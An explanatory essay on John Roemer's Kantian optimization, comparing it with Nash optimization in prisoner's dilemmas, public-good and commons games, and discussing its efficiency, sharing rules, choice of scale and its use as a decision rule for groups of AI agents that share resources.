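# Roemer's Kantian optimization as a decision rule for AI agents, and its exposure to a free-riding Nash optimizer

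## Social dilemmas, Nash optimization and groups of AI agents

When an outcome depends on what several agents do, an agent that follows Kantian optimization takes the action it would want every agent in the group to take. The economist John Roemer developed this rule to explain how people cooperate, and researchers have since tried it on software. *Kantian Equilibrium in the Age of Multi-Agent Systems*, for instance, tests it on language models that share limited computing resources. Economists usually assume instead that agents are Nash optimizers, each doing what is best for itself given what the others are doing. A group whose members all follow Roemer's rule often ends up much better off than a group of Nash optimizers. But a lone member that switches to Nash optimization can benefit from the restraint of the rest. How much it gains and how much the others lose matter to anyone considering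 building AI agents on the rule.

### Games, equilibria and dilemmas

In *How we cooperate … perhaps*, Roemer (2015) uses "game" to mean a situation in which each player has preferences over the actions of all the players. The players can be people, firms or computer programs. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player.

The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later added the story about two prisoners to make the idea easier for an audience of psychologists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). The game itself can be written as a table. Two players, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect, and each cell gives A's payoff and then B's.

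| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. So A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game. A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing its own action alone. A Nash optimizer is an agent that takes the other agents' actions as fixed and picks the action best for itself. Roemer calls this reasoning "autarchic" because each player treats the others as an inert part of the environment.

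A Nash optimizer need not be selfish in the ordinary sense, because its payoffs can represent any goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when members of a group rationally pursue their goals, whatever those are, they may all achieve less than if they had not. Two programs that each work faithfully for a different charity could end up in the bottom right-hand cell as easily as two selfish ones.

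An outcome is Pareto efficient when no other available outcome makes someone better off and no one worse off. Mutual defection is not efficient, because both players do better under mutual cooperation, which is efficient. An efficient outcome can still be unfair. The outcome of 5 and 0 is efficient because any change that helped the player with 0 would leave the other player worse off.

Mutual cooperation is efficient here partly because it gives each player 3, which is more than the average of the 5 and 0 they get when only one defects. If the reward for defecting alone were 7, two players who each defected at random one time in six would average about 3.08, slightly more than two steady cooperators get. The action labeled "cooperate" is therefore not always the one that serves everybody best.

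A social dilemma is a game in which individually best choices leave everyone worse off than some available alternative. The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest example. In such a game, an agent's individually best choice is often to free ride, which means benefiting from what others contribute, or from what they refrain from taking, while contributing less or taking more itself.

### A public good and a commons

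A game with two players and two actions is too small to show how large the losses can get. In the next two games, each agent chooses an amount, and the outcome depends on the size of the group.

The first is a public good, something that benefits every member of the group whoever paid for it. A library of tests that every program in a team can run would be an example. Let there be ten agents, and let agent i contribute an amount xᵢ. Its payoff is

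S − xᵢ²/2

where S is the sum of all ten contributions. Every agent enjoys the whole of S. The cost, xᵢ²/2, falls on the contributor alone, and it climbs quickly: a contribution of 1 costs 0.5, a contribution of 2 costs 2, and a contribution of 3 costs 4.5.

A Nash optimizer takes the other nine contributions as given. Contributing slightly more raises S, and so its benefit, by 1 per extra unit. It also lowers the agent's payoff by xᵢ per extra unit, the derivative of xᵢ²/2. The agent therefore increases its contribution until xᵢ reaches 1. With ten such agents, S is 10 and each agent's payoff is 10 − 0.5 = 9.5.

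All ten agents would do better if they each contributed 2, since each would then earn 20 − 2 = 18. Under the Kantian rule, they would each contribute 10 and earn 50. But a Nash optimizer won't raise its contribution from 1 to 2 alone, because its own payoff would fall from 9.5 to 9, while the other nine agents' payoffs would each rise to 10.5. It contributes 1 whatever the others contribute, and would still do so in a group of a hundred.

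The second game involves a commons, a resource that many agents use and that yields less to each as total use grows. Roemer gives the example of a lake where every hour one fisher spends fishing lowers the hourly catch of all the others. His numerical example is a game that Walker and Ostrom used in experiments.

Eight players each hold some tokens. A token that a player keeps out of the common pool earns a sure 0.05. The tokens in the pool earn, all together,

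0.01 × (23X − X²/4)

where X is the total number of tokens in it, and the players split this sum in proportion to what each put in. Dividing by X gives the return on a single token, 0.23 − 0.0025X. Taking off the 0.05 that the token could have earned elsewhere leaves a net return of 0.18 − 0.0025X. An agent that invests xᵢ tokens therefore gains

xᵢ × (0.18 − 0.0025X)

over what it would have had by staying out. Assume that nobody ever runs short of tokens.

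What does a Nash optimizer do here? One more token in the pool earns it the going net return. The same token also lowers the return on every token in the pool by 0.0025, and the agent counts this loss only on the xᵢ tokens that belong to it. So it invests until

0.18 − 0.0025X − 0.0025xᵢ = 0

which simplifies to X + xᵢ = 72. If all eight agents behave alike, X is 8xᵢ, so 9xᵢ = 72 and each invests 8. The pool then holds 64 tokens, the net return on each has shrunk to 0.02, and each agent gains 0.16.

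Again, all eight agents would prefer that everyone cut back. Each would earn 0.28 if they all used 7 tokens, and 0.405 if they all used the 4.5 that the Kantian rule prescribes. But again nobody cuts back first, because an agent that went down to 7 alone would earn 0.1575 instead of 0.16, while its seven neighbours would each earn 0.18 without changing anything.

In the commons game, a Nash optimizer's best investment is 36 minus half of the others' total, whereas in the public good game it doesn't depend on what the others do. For every two tokens that the others take out of the pool, the Nash optimizer puts one more in, so it partly offsets the restraint of agents that hold back. The two games are otherwise similar, and Roemer even calls the free-rider problem another name for the tragedy of the commons.

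### Which groups of AI agents face a dilemma?

These calculations all assume that each agent has its own payoff and that what raises one agent's payoff can lower another's. Whether this is true of a group of AI agents depends on how their owners reward them, so it helps to distinguish three kinds of deployment.

Suppose a company runs ten copies of one system on one job and rewards every copy for the result of the whole job. This is a common-payoff game, one in which all agents receive the same reward. No copy can gain at another's expense, so none can free ride. The same happens in the prisoner's dilemma if both players receive the sum of the two payoffs. Cooperating then yields 6 rather than 5 if the other player cooperates, and 5 rather than 2 if the other defects, so neither player gains by defecting.

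The copies can still interfere with one another. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes at length how agents that serve a single organisation can fail because one misreads what another passed on or fills a gap with a wrong guess. Better communication can fix these failures, but it does little about a free rider, which may understand the situation perfectly.

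Agents with the same owner can still have different payoffs if the owner scores or budgets them separately. Reid and colleagues describe an organisation that gives a team of agents a fixed daily pool of credits for an API, the interface through which a program calls on an outside service. Each agent has its own task, makes calls whenever they help with it, and has no reason to economise. The team uses up the credits well before the daily reset and every task stalls, including the tasks of agents that used the service sparingly. The owner created the dilemma with its own accounting and can presumably end it by changing what it rewards.

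That solution is unavailable when the agents belong to different owners and draw on a shared resource. In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues describe "artificial commons" such as open-source codebases, public databases and computing power. They also warn that individually well-behaved agents do not automatically form a cooperative society.

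GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software development, gives a sense of the scale. *GitHub，被AI 打穿了* (宇航猿, 2026), a Chinese account, reports that programmers and their AI agents sent the site 275 million commits (saved changes to code) in one week of 2026, against about a billion in all of 2025. It also counts at least eight major incidents in the first three months of 2026. In June, *AI‑driven GitHub outages pushed Microsoft into an unexpected alliance with Amazon* (Okemwa, 2026) reported that Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had turned to its competitor Amazon for help with the demand. By August, monthly commits had doubled in four months, and *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* (Campbell, 2026) traced another outage to "capacity failures" at the new peak.

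The outages at GitHub do not prove that anybody's agents were playing a Nash equilibrium. GitHub's technology chief, Vlad Fedorov, blamed the growing load, but also services so tightly coupled that a local fault spreads, and poor defences against clients that send abnormal traffic. The failure of 9 February came after GitHub's own engineers cut the refresh time of a cache from 12 hours to 2. Still, the incentives are those of a social dilemma, because an owner who sets more agents to work gets the full benefit of their output and bears only a small share of the slowdown.

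Reid and colleagues consulted companies in several industries and found that, as of mid-2026, organisations had plenty of agents but rarely built systems in which agents coordinate by design. Coding was the main exception, since commercial coding agents already start helper agents to work on parts of a task in parallel. But agents can share a budget or a server without being designed to work together, so social dilemmas may well arise before coordinated systems become common.

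The phrase "the agents share a cooperative objective" can therefore mean three different things. It may mean that the agents always receive the same reward, in which case free riding is impossible. It may mean only that their instructions read alike. In the experiment of *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), for example, four language-model agents draw on one energy reserve that recovers if they use it moderately. Each agent's objective is to keep its own electricity on, and none is instructed to preserve the reserve. Their objectives are worded identically, but a unit of energy that goes to one agent is no longer available to the other three. Finally, the phrase may mean that the agents all follow a cooperative rule while their payoffs stay private. This is the case in a group of Kantian agents, where an agent can gain by quietly dropping the rule.

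### Roemer's question

John Roemer is an economist and political scientist at Yale University, known for his work on Marxian economics and distributive justice. It bothered him that economists could use Nash equilibrium to explain step by step how self-interested agents who ignore one another's reasoning reach a stable outcome, but had no comparable explanation for agents who cooperate. Cooperative game theory assumes that a coalition can secure certain payoffs without explaining how its members do it. Other economists had explained cooperation by adding punishments to the game, or by adding altruism and a sense of fairness to people's preferences. Roemer thinks people can cooperate without caring about each other. For example, two hunters who need each other to bring down a deer may each want only their own share of the meat. So he left the preferences unchanged and asked whether the agents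 might be optimizing in a different way.

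## The Kantian rule defined, and why its outcomes are efficient

Roemer (2019), in *How We Cooperate*, calls his decision rule Kantian optimization, after Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only in ways they could want everybody to act. A Kantian agent considers only the payoff it would get itself if everyone acted the same way.

### The simple Kantian equilibrium

Suppose that n agents choose from the same range of actions, and let Vᵢ be the payoff of agent i. An action x* is a simple Kantian equilibrium if, for every agent i and every available action x,

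Vᵢ(x*, x*, …, x*) ≥ Vᵢ(x, x, …, x)

In a Kantian equilibrium, no agent would prefer any other common action. Agents in a symmetric game all have the same payoff function, so they maximize the same thing and arrive at the same answer without talking to each other. *Kant-Q* (2026), a paper on learning algorithms, extends this existence result to symmetric Markov games, which are games whose state changes over time.

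Roemer credits the formulation to Brekke, Kverndokk and Nyborg, whose agents look for the action that would be best for society if everyone took it. Each of Roemer's agents looks for the action that would be best for itself if everyone took it. These actions are the same when all agents have the same payoffs, but not when their payoffs differ.

In the public good game, a Kantian agent sets all ten contributions to x. The total is then 10x, and its payoff is

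10x − x²/2

One more unit from everybody brings the agent 10 and costs it x, so it stops at x = 10. All ten agents do the same calculation, and each earns 100 − 50 = 50, compared with 9.5 in a group of Nash optimizers. In a group of n Kantian agents, each contributes n and earns n²/2, so with a hundred agents each would earn 5,000, compared with 99.5 if they were all Nash optimizers.

In the commons game, the agent supposes that all eight players put x tokens into the pool. The pool then holds 8x tokens, and the agent gains

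x × (0.18 − 0.02x)

over what it would have had by staying out. This is largest at x = 4.5. The pool holds 36 tokens instead of the Nash optimizers' 64, each token earns a net 0.09 instead of 0.02, and each agent gains 0.405 instead of 0.16.

Players in Walker and Ostrom's experiment could invest only whole tokens, so they could not invest 4.5. Each player gains 0.40 whether all invest 4 or all invest 5, so the rule does not select a single action. If half of the agents invest 4 and the other half 5, those investing 4 gain 0.36 each and those investing 5 gain 0.45. Kantian agents would need a convention for breaking such ties.

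### Why no other outcome is better for everyone

The best common action gives the best outcome among those in which all the agents act alike. Roemer shows that in strictly monotone games, no outcome in which they act differently is better for all of them. A game is strictly monotone if an agent's payoff always moves in the same direction when another agent increases its action. The payoff always rises in the public good game, and in the commons game it always falls, at least for an agent that has tokens in the pool.

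Take a symmetric game with two agents and rising payoffs. Write V(x, y) for what an agent gets when it plays x and the other plays y, and let x* be the simple Kantian equilibrium. Now suppose that some uneven pair of actions, a low one L and a high one H, leaves neither agent worse off than x* does and makes at least one better off. The agent that plays H gets V(H, L), which is at least V(x*, x*). If the other agent raised its action from L to H, the payoff of the agent at H would rise:

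V(H, H) > V(H, L) ≥ V(x*, x*)

So the agents would do better if both played H than if both played x*, which contradicts x* being the best common action. When payoffs fall instead of rising, lowering the high action to L leads to the same contradiction for the agent that plays L.

Monotonicity guarantees that any uneven outcome contains an agent that would gain if the others copied it, namely the biggest contributor to a public good or the most restrained user of a commons. If that agent liked the uneven outcome as much as x*, then universal copying would produce a common action that it likes more than x*. The argument also works for larger groups, with everyone raised to the biggest contributor's level or lowered to the smallest taker's.

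Roemer also gives a proof for games with concave payoffs, where the payoff from the average of two outcomes is never less than the average of their payoffs. The proof replaces the agents' uneven actions with their average. It applies to the public good game but not to the commons game, where payoffs are not jointly concave in an agent's own investment and the others' investments, so the commons game needs the monotonicity argument.

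Monotonicity also explains why Nash optimizers reach inefficient outcomes. Roemer notes that when payoffs are smooth, a Nash equilibrium of a monotone game is always inefficient unless some agent is at the edge of its range of actions. At an equilibrium away from those edges, a tiny change in an agent's own action barely affects its payoff, while the same change by the others noticeably raises or lowers it. So everyone would gain if everyone moved slightly in the direction that helps the others.

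### Where the best common action falls short

Without monotonicity, the rule can fail even when everyone follows it. In the battle of the sexes, a woman and a man want to spend the evening together, but she prefers a dance and he prefers a boxing match. In Roemer's version, whoever goes alone to their own favourite event gets b, and whoever goes alone to the other's favourite gets 0. If they go to the same event, the one who prefers it gets 1 and the other gets a, where 0 < b < a < 1.

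She wants them both to go to the dance and he wants them both to go to the boxing, so they do not agree on a common action. They can agree if the available actions are "go to my favourite" and "go to the other's favourite", but then they always miss each other when both take the same action.

They can do better by choosing at random. If each goes to their own favourite with probability p, each can expect

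(1 + a)p − (1 + a − b)p²

which is largest at

p* = (1 + a) / (2(1 + a − b))

With Roemer's values of a = 0.75 and b = 0.01, p* is about 0.503 and each player has an expected payoff of 0.440. In the Nash equilibrium where both randomize, they insist on their favourites more often, with probability 0.575, and their expected payoff is 0.431. Kantian agents can never do worse than in a symmetric Nash equilibrium like this one, because all players use the same strategy in it, and that strategy is one of the common actions Kantian agents compare.

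Still, 0.440 each is inefficient. If both went to the boxing, she would get 0.75 and he would get 1. The proof of efficiency does not apply because the game is not monotone. She wants him at the boxing if she is going there herself, but at the dance if she is going to the dance.

They could also toss one coin that both can see and use it to choose where they both go, which would give each an expected payoff of 0.875. Two programs could do this by reading the same random number. In Roemer's mixed equilibrium, each player randomizes separately. *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) argues from cases like this that Roemer's definition is too narrow, and proposes counting such coordinated protocols as Kantian in a class of symmetric games.

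Prisoner's dilemmas remain strictly monotone when the players randomize, because a player always gains if the other cooperates more often. The simple Kantian equilibrium is therefore efficient in expected payoffs, as long as the players randomize separately. But it may include some defection. Roemer sets the payoff from mutual cooperation at 0 and that from mutual defection at −b. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 1, and the cooperator gets −c, where 0 < b < c. If c is at least 1, the best common strategy is to cooperate every time. If c is below 1, it is to cooperate with probability

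p* = (2b + 1 − c) / (2(1 + b − c))

This formula gives the one-in-six chance of defection in the earlier dilemma where a lone defector gets 7 instead of 5. On Roemer's scale, that dilemma has b = 0.5 and c = 0.75, so p* is 5/6. If a lone defector gets 5, c is 1.5 and Kantian agents always cooperate. With the reward of 7, the agents would again do better with a shared coin that decides which of them defects while the other cooperates, averaging 3.5 instead of 3.08.

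p* never falls below one half, however tempting defection becomes. Full cooperation is the best common strategy whenever it gives each player at least the average of the two players' payoffs when only one cooperates. The same threshold holds in the game of chicken, where both players do worst if neither yields.

Efficiency also covers only the agents inside the game. Roemer discusses a British farm that divided a fixed daily wage bill among about 40 fruit pickers in proportion to how much each picked. A picker who works harder takes pay from the others, so every picker would most like all of them to pick nothing, since they would share the same money without the effort. Roemer concedes that no farmer would keep paying for that. But the economists who studied the farm found that pickers worked more slowly the longer they had worked under the scheme. An owner who divides a fixed reward among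 AI agents according to relative performance creates the same game, and an outcome that is efficient for the agents could be bad for the owner.

### Agents that differ

Sometimes agents differ only in the roles chance has assigned them. In the trust game, both players start with an amount M. Player One sends some of it to Player Two, who receives a times what was sent and returns as much as they like. If both players are Nash optimizers, Player One sends nothing because Player Two would return nothing.

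Roemer's game begins with the players drawing lots for the two roles. Before the draw, both are in the same position, and a player who dislikes risk would want Player One to send everything and Player Two to return half of the combined wealth. If each player starts with M = 10 and the amount sent is multiplied by a = 3, Player One sends 10, Player Two then holds 40, and each finishes with 20. In an experiment that Roemer cites, 11 of 34 first movers sent everything, and three of their partners returned exactly half.

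Lasting differences are harder to deal with. If one fisher tires sooner than another, they will usually disagree about how many hours everyone should fish, and there is no simple Kantian equilibrium. Roemer solves this by having agents universalize a *change* in their actions instead of the actions themselves.

A profile of actions (x₁, …, xₙ) is a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium if no agent would like to see all the actions multiplied by a common factor. Formally, for every agent i,

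Vᵢ(rx₁, …, rxₙ) is largest at r = 1

where r can be any number from zero up. A fisher who would like 10% more time on the lake takes it only if she would like everyone to fish 10% longer. Roemer (2010), in *Kantian Equilibrium*, used the name "Kantian equilibrium" for this version alone, before other versions joined it.

A profile is an additive Kantian equilibrium if no agent would like a common amount added to all the actions, so that for every agent i,

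Vᵢ(x₁ + r, …, xₙ + r) is largest at r = 0

Here r can also be negative, as long as no action falls below zero. A hunter who would like a two-hour nap takes it only if he would like all the hunters to take one.

Roemer (2018) states that every simple, multiplicative and additive Kantian equilibrium is efficient in strictly monotone games. The argument for two identical agents carries over with a small change. Suppose that each agent's payoff rises with the others' actions, that x is a multiplicative equilibrium with only positive actions, and that some profile y is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Let r be the largest ratio of any agent's action in y to its action in x. Multiplying every action in x by r gives the agent with this ratio the same action as in y, and gives the others actions at least as high as in y. If any of the others' actions is higher, this agent prefers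 the rescaled profile to y, and therefore to x. If none is higher, the rescaled profile is y, which someone prefers to x. In both cases an agent wants to rescale x, which contradicts the assumption that x is an equilibrium. The proof for additive equilibria uses the largest difference instead of the largest ratio.

The actions have to be positive because, as Roemer mentions in a note, a profile in which nobody does anything is a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium. Zero times any factor is still zero, so if ten agents contribute nothing to the public good and earn nothing, no factor would raise their earnings. Under the additive version, they would all prefer to add something.

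### Fishers, hunters and sharing rules

Roemer's two main examples are fishers who keep what they catch and hunters who divide the meat equally. Let hᵢ be the hours person i works, T the group's total hours, and F(T) the total catch. Each extra hour adds less than the one before, and F′(T) is what one more hour would add. Let mᵢ be the amount of food that would just compensate person i for working another hour.

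A fisher who works hᵢ of the T hours gets the fraction hᵢ/T of the catch. If everyone fishes longer by a small fraction t, all these fractions stay the same. Total hours grow by tT, so the catch grows by tT × F′(T), and fisher i keeps hᵢ/T of that, which comes to thᵢ × F′(T). The extra work is thᵢ hours, and the fisher values them at thᵢ × mᵢ. Nobody wants to rescale when these amounts are equal, which gives the first-order condition

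mᵢ = F′(T) for every i

Each hunter in a band of n gets F(T)/n. If everyone hunts for a small extra time t, total hours grow by nt and the catch grows by nt × F′(T). Each hunter's share of the extra catch is t × F′(T), and hunter i needs t × mᵢ to make up for the extra work. So the condition is again mᵢ = F′(T).

This is the condition for efficiency in the economy as a whole. If it failed because some fisher would work another hour for less fish than the hour adds to the total catch, that fisher could work the hour, keep all the extra fish and be better off without making anyone else worse off.

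A Nash optimizer in a large fishing fleet compares mᵢ with the average catch per hour, which is higher than F′(T), so it fishes too long. In a hunting band, it compares mᵢ with only F′(T)/n and hunts too little. Roemer points out that the Kantian rule of thumb is no more complicated than the Nash rule and requires the same information: what everyone is doing now, how the catch depends on total hours, and one's own preferences.

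But the change that agents universalize has to fit how they share output. Multiplying everyone's hours by the same factor leaves the fishers' proportional shares unchanged. Adding an hour for everyone gives each hunter, who gets an equal share, exactly what one hour produces. If fishers use the additive version or hunters the multiplicative one, the efficiency condition no longer holds.

In a made-up example, two fishers share a lake and together catch 12T − T²/2 fish in T combined hours. Fisher A tires quickly, and working h hours is as bad for A as losing h²/2 fish. For fisher B, it is only as bad as losing h²/4 fish. Each keeps their own catch.

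| | Hours of A and B | A's payoff | B's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 4.36 and 6.55 | 19.04 | 32.13 | 51.17 |
| Multiplicative Kantian equilibrium | 3 and 6 | 18 | 36 | 54 |
| Additive Kantian equilibrium | 3.79 and 5.05 | 21.54 | 31.91 | 53.45 |

In the additive equilibrium, it would take 3.79 fish to compensate A for the last hour of fishing, but only 2.53 to compensate B. Both would be better off if B took over some of A's fishing and gave A fish in return. The additive outcome is therefore efficient among outcomes in which each fisher keeps their own catch, but not among all outcomes possible on the lake. The multiplicative outcome is efficient in both senses.

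Roemer (2012), in *Kantian optimization*, proves that proportional sharing is the only rule under which the multiplicative version is efficient in all economies of this type. A continuum of sharing rules lies between proportional and equal sharing, and each is efficient under its own Kantian version. Each rule adds a constant β to everyone's effort and shares output in proportion to these sums. The agents then imagine multiplying effort plus β, instead of effort itself, by a common factor. With β at zero this is the multiplicative version, and as β grows without limit it approaches the additive one. Roemer suspects that the versions in between are too arcane for human societies, though they would be easy to program. No sharing rule makes the outcomes of Nash optimizers efficient in every economy with a finite number of agents.

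Public goods are more forgiving. Both versions are efficient there even if the contributors differ, although they distribute the contributions differently.

### How agents reach an equilibrium

Roemer also describes a process by which Kantian agents could find these profiles. Given everyone's current actions, each agent works out the factor by which it would like to multiply all of them, then multiplies its own action by that factor. The agents generally favour different factors, so some actions change more than others. They repeat this until none of them wants a change. Roemer reports that in well-behaved cases the process converges to a Kantian equilibrium, much as Nash optimizers that keep responding to each other can converge to a Nash equilibrium. He proves convergence for the additive version with two agents who share output equally and measure the burden of effort in units of output,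 and says that it also holds for larger groups.

In the commons game, the multiplicative process takes only one step. When the pool holds X tokens, every agent prefers the factor 36/X, however many of those tokens it invested. If eight agents each start at the Nash investment of 8 tokens, they multiply it by 36/64 and reach 4.5 tokens each.

However, they keep whatever proportions they started with. Suppose one agent has 22 tokens in the pool and the other seven have 6 each. The same factor takes the first agent to 12.375 tokens, for a gain of 1.11, and each of the others to 3.375, for a gain of 0.30. None of them wants to rescale again, so this unequal profile is also an efficient multiplicative Kantian equilibrium. An agent that takes a large share before the Kantian reasoning begins can therefore keep its advantage. The example also shows that the simple, multiplicative and additive equilibria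 of a symmetric game coincide only for profiles in which all agents act alike, although Roemer states that they coincide without this restriction.

The process can also fail to settle. In the public good game, an agent's favoured factor changes its contribution from xᵢ to S/xᵢ, where S is the current total. If five agents start at 5 and five at 20, they move to 25 and 6.25, then to 6.25 and 25, and keep swapping indefinitely. In this example, if each agent moves only halfway to its target each round, all ten are within 0.01 of the efficient contribution of 10 after ten rounds. With the additive version, they all reach 10 in one step.

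### The choice of scale

All of this assumes that the agents agree on what counts as the same change. A 10% increase in everyone's work differs from a 10% cut in everyone's leisure, and Kantian agents may accept one while rejecting the other. A Nash equilibrium does not depend on how one describes the actions. A fisher who cannot gain by changing hours of work cannot gain by changing hours of leisure, since these are the same choice.

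In *The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria*, Sloev and Lianos (2026) show how much depends on this choice in games with concave payoffs where all agents affect each other in the same direction. They give each agent a floor cᵢ, a lower bound on its action, and have the agents rescale only the part above it, xᵢ − cᵢ. They prove that for any efficient outcome in which every agent does something, some set of floors makes that outcome a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium.

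For two agents, the proof is geometric. On a plot with A's action on one axis and B's on the other, each agent has an indifference curve through the efficient outcome, connecting the points that the agent likes equally well. The two curves touch there without crossing, so they share a tangent. Rescaling moves the agents along the straight line from the zero point through their current actions. If this line is the tangent, neither agent gains from a small step along it, and because payoffs are concave, neither gains from a large one. If the tangent misses the zero point, the zero point can be moved to any point on the tangent where both actions are positive and lower than in the efficient outcome. The coordinates of that point are the two floors. In larger groups there is also a direction in which no agent's payoff changes at first, and the floors are found by moving backward along it from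 the efficient outcome.

An efficient Kantian equilibrium can leave an agent worse off than it would be if everyone were a Nash optimizer. In the public good game with only two agents, A and B, each contributes 2 and earns 2 if both floors are zero. If A's floor is instead 0.5 and B's is 2.5, contributions of 1.5 from A and 3 from B form a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium. If both agents raised the part above their floors by a small fraction t, the total would grow by 1.5t, but so would each agent's costs, and neither would want the change. The outcome is efficient, but A earns 3.375 and B earns nothing, while two Nash optimizers would have earned 1.5 each.

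Sloev and Lianos present their theorem as a way to separate efficiency from fairness. A planner can select an efficient outcome by any standard of justice, set the floors accordingly and leave the rest to the agents. They do not model how the agents agree on the floors, and B in the example would have good reason to refuse. Floors also have another use. An action that counts as zero stays at zero whatever the factor, and Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization*, base a defence against Nash optimizers on this.

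"The same change" is even harder to define when agents do different kinds of work. Roemer extends the efficiency results to some economies where, for example, one agent supplies labour and another capital, but finds it hard to argue that multiplying such different inputs by the same number is a fair change. Roemer concludes that the approach does not clearly extend to these cases.

### When the poorer agent prefers Nash

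An efficient outcome need not be better for everyone than the inefficient outcome it replaces. In the table's lake example, the multiplicative equilibrium raises the fishers' total payoff from 51.17 to 54 but lowers the payoff of A, who tires quickly, from 19.04 to 18. The additive equilibrium benefits A but leaves B slightly worse off than before.

Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality*, study this problem with two agents that have the same preferences but different endowments. Each divides its endowment between a public good and private consumption. If the agents contribute B in total and agent i consumes cᵢ, its payoff is

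ln B + ln cᵢ

This ranks outcomes in the same order as the product B × cᵢ, which is easier to read. Suppose the poorer agent has 10 units and the richer one has 15.

| | Contributions (poorer, richer) | Consumption (poorer, richer) | B × cᵢ (poorer, richer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 1.67, 6.67 | 8.33, 8.33 | 69.4, 69.4 |
| Agents rescale contributions | 5, 7.5 | 5, 7.5 | 62.5, 93.8 |
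| Agents rescale consumption, equal split | 3.75, 8.75 | 6.25, 6.25 | 78.1, 78.1 |

If the two agents rescale their contributions, each gives half of its endowment. Compared with their Nash contributions, the poorer agent triples its own, while the richer one increases its own by only an eighth. As Nash optimizers, they consume equal amounts because the richer agent contributes most of the public good, and the poorer agent loses this advantage when both become Kantian. The richer agent always gains from the switch, but Sloev and Lianos show that the poorer agent gains only if the richer agent's endowment is less than 5/4 of its own.

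If the richer agent first gives the poorer one 1.5 units, both do better than they would as Nash optimizers. The endowments become 11.5 and 13.5, which is within the limit, and the products under the contribution scale are 71.9 and 84.4, compared with 69.4 for each agent in the Nash outcome. The transfer does not change the Nash figure, because in this model the Nash outcome depends only on the sum of the endowments as long as both agents contribute.

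The agents could instead rescale their consumption. The poorer agent prefers the equal split in the last row of the table to both other outcomes, while the richer one would rather rescale contributions. The equal split is only one of many equilibria on the consumption scale, because the equilibrium condition fixes total consumption at 12.5 but not how much each agent gets. The agents therefore still have to bargain over the division. Sloev and Lianos suggest that agents might settle for the contribution scale to avoid this bargaining, even if the consumption scale could give them a fairer result. They assume throughout that the agents keep their promises, so none of these difficulties comes from free riding.

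Grillo (2026), in *Cooperation via Universalization in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas*, instead defines acting alike by the results of the actions. Two agents act alike if their actions together divide the surplus over the uncooperative outcome equally or proportionally. This guarantees that everyone does better than in the Nash equilibrium. But an agent would presumably have to know what the others gain to apply this definition, whereas Roemer's agents need to know only their own preferences. The definition also leaves open whether the division should be equal or proportional.

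Someone therefore has to choose the scale before Kantian agents can use the rule, and the choice helps determine who gains. Roemer acknowledges that fishers who multiply everyone's hours implicitly accept that the owner of a faster boat is entitled to the advantage it brings. A company that owns all the agents in a group can write the scale into their programs, but agents with different owners would have to agree on one. In the example with 10 and 15 units, the richer agent's owner would propose rescaling contributions, and the poorer agent's owner would do better to refuse and stay with Nash optimization.

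## The Kantian rule compared with a shared reward

A company that owns every agent in a group can decide what to reward them for. It could reward each agent for the group's total result and let them all remain Nash optimizers. In the public good game with ten agents, the payoffs add up to

10S − (x₁² + x₂² + … + x₁₀²)/2

One more unit from agent i raises this total by 10, because all ten agents enjoy it, and lowers it by xᵢ. So a Nash optimizer that receives the total contributes 10 whatever the others do, the same as a Kantian agent. A designer might wonder why the agents need a new decision rule if a shared reward leads to the same contributions.

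### Where the two approaches agree

Roemer shows that they also agree in fishing economies with quasi-linear payoffs, where each agent's payoff is its output minus a private cost. Let two fishers, A and B, keep what they catch. Let F(T) again be the total catch from T hours, and let cᵢ(hᵢ) be the cost to fisher i, measured in fish, of working hᵢ hours. Their payoffs add up to

F(T) − c_A(h_A) − c_B(h_B)

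The division of the catch does not affect the shared reward, because a fish that moves from A to B leaves the total unchanged. A Nash optimizer that receives this reward works until the burden of one more hour equals what the hour adds to the total catch. The same condition, mᵢ = F′(T), holds in a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium. In the earlier lake example, fishers with a shared reward would work 3 and 6 hours and reach the same combined payoff of 54.

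An advantage of the shared reward is that Nash optimizers that receive the total do not have to adapt their reasoning to the way output is shared, whereas Kantian agents have to fit the change they universalize to it. The designer also does not have to measure everyone's costs. Rewarding each agent with the whole output minus its own cost would lead to the same choices, because an agent's choice does not affect what the others' work costs them. This is easy if the reward is a number in a training program, but if it is actual fish, the designer would need twice as many fish as the agents caught.

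The commons game shows a weakness of the shared reward. The eight agents' net gains add up to

X × (0.18 − 0.0025X)

which is largest when the pool holds 36 tokens. Since the reward depends only on the pool's size, any division of the 36 tokens is a Nash equilibrium, and each agent's best investment is 36 minus whatever the others invest. Suppose all eight start at 8 tokens and adjust at the same moment. Each sees 56 tokens from the others and withdraws completely. Each then sees an empty pool and puts in 36, so the pool holds 288 tokens and every token loses 0.54. Agents that adjust one at a time avoid this and stop at a total of 36. Kantian agents that start at 8 tokens each can move together and go straight to 4.5.

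Agents with different owners have nobody to set a shared reward for them. The owners could sign a contract to pool their results, but Huang, Tharas and colleagues argue in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (2026) that contracts leave gaps. In their example, two firms assign AI agents to a joint software project. A contract can stop an agent from contributing nothing, but it cannot distinguish high effort from low, so both agents settle for low effort. They prove that some loss remains under every contract in the class they study. However, they assume most of this conclusion by supposing that in some situations no efficient outcome is an equilibrium under any of these contracts.

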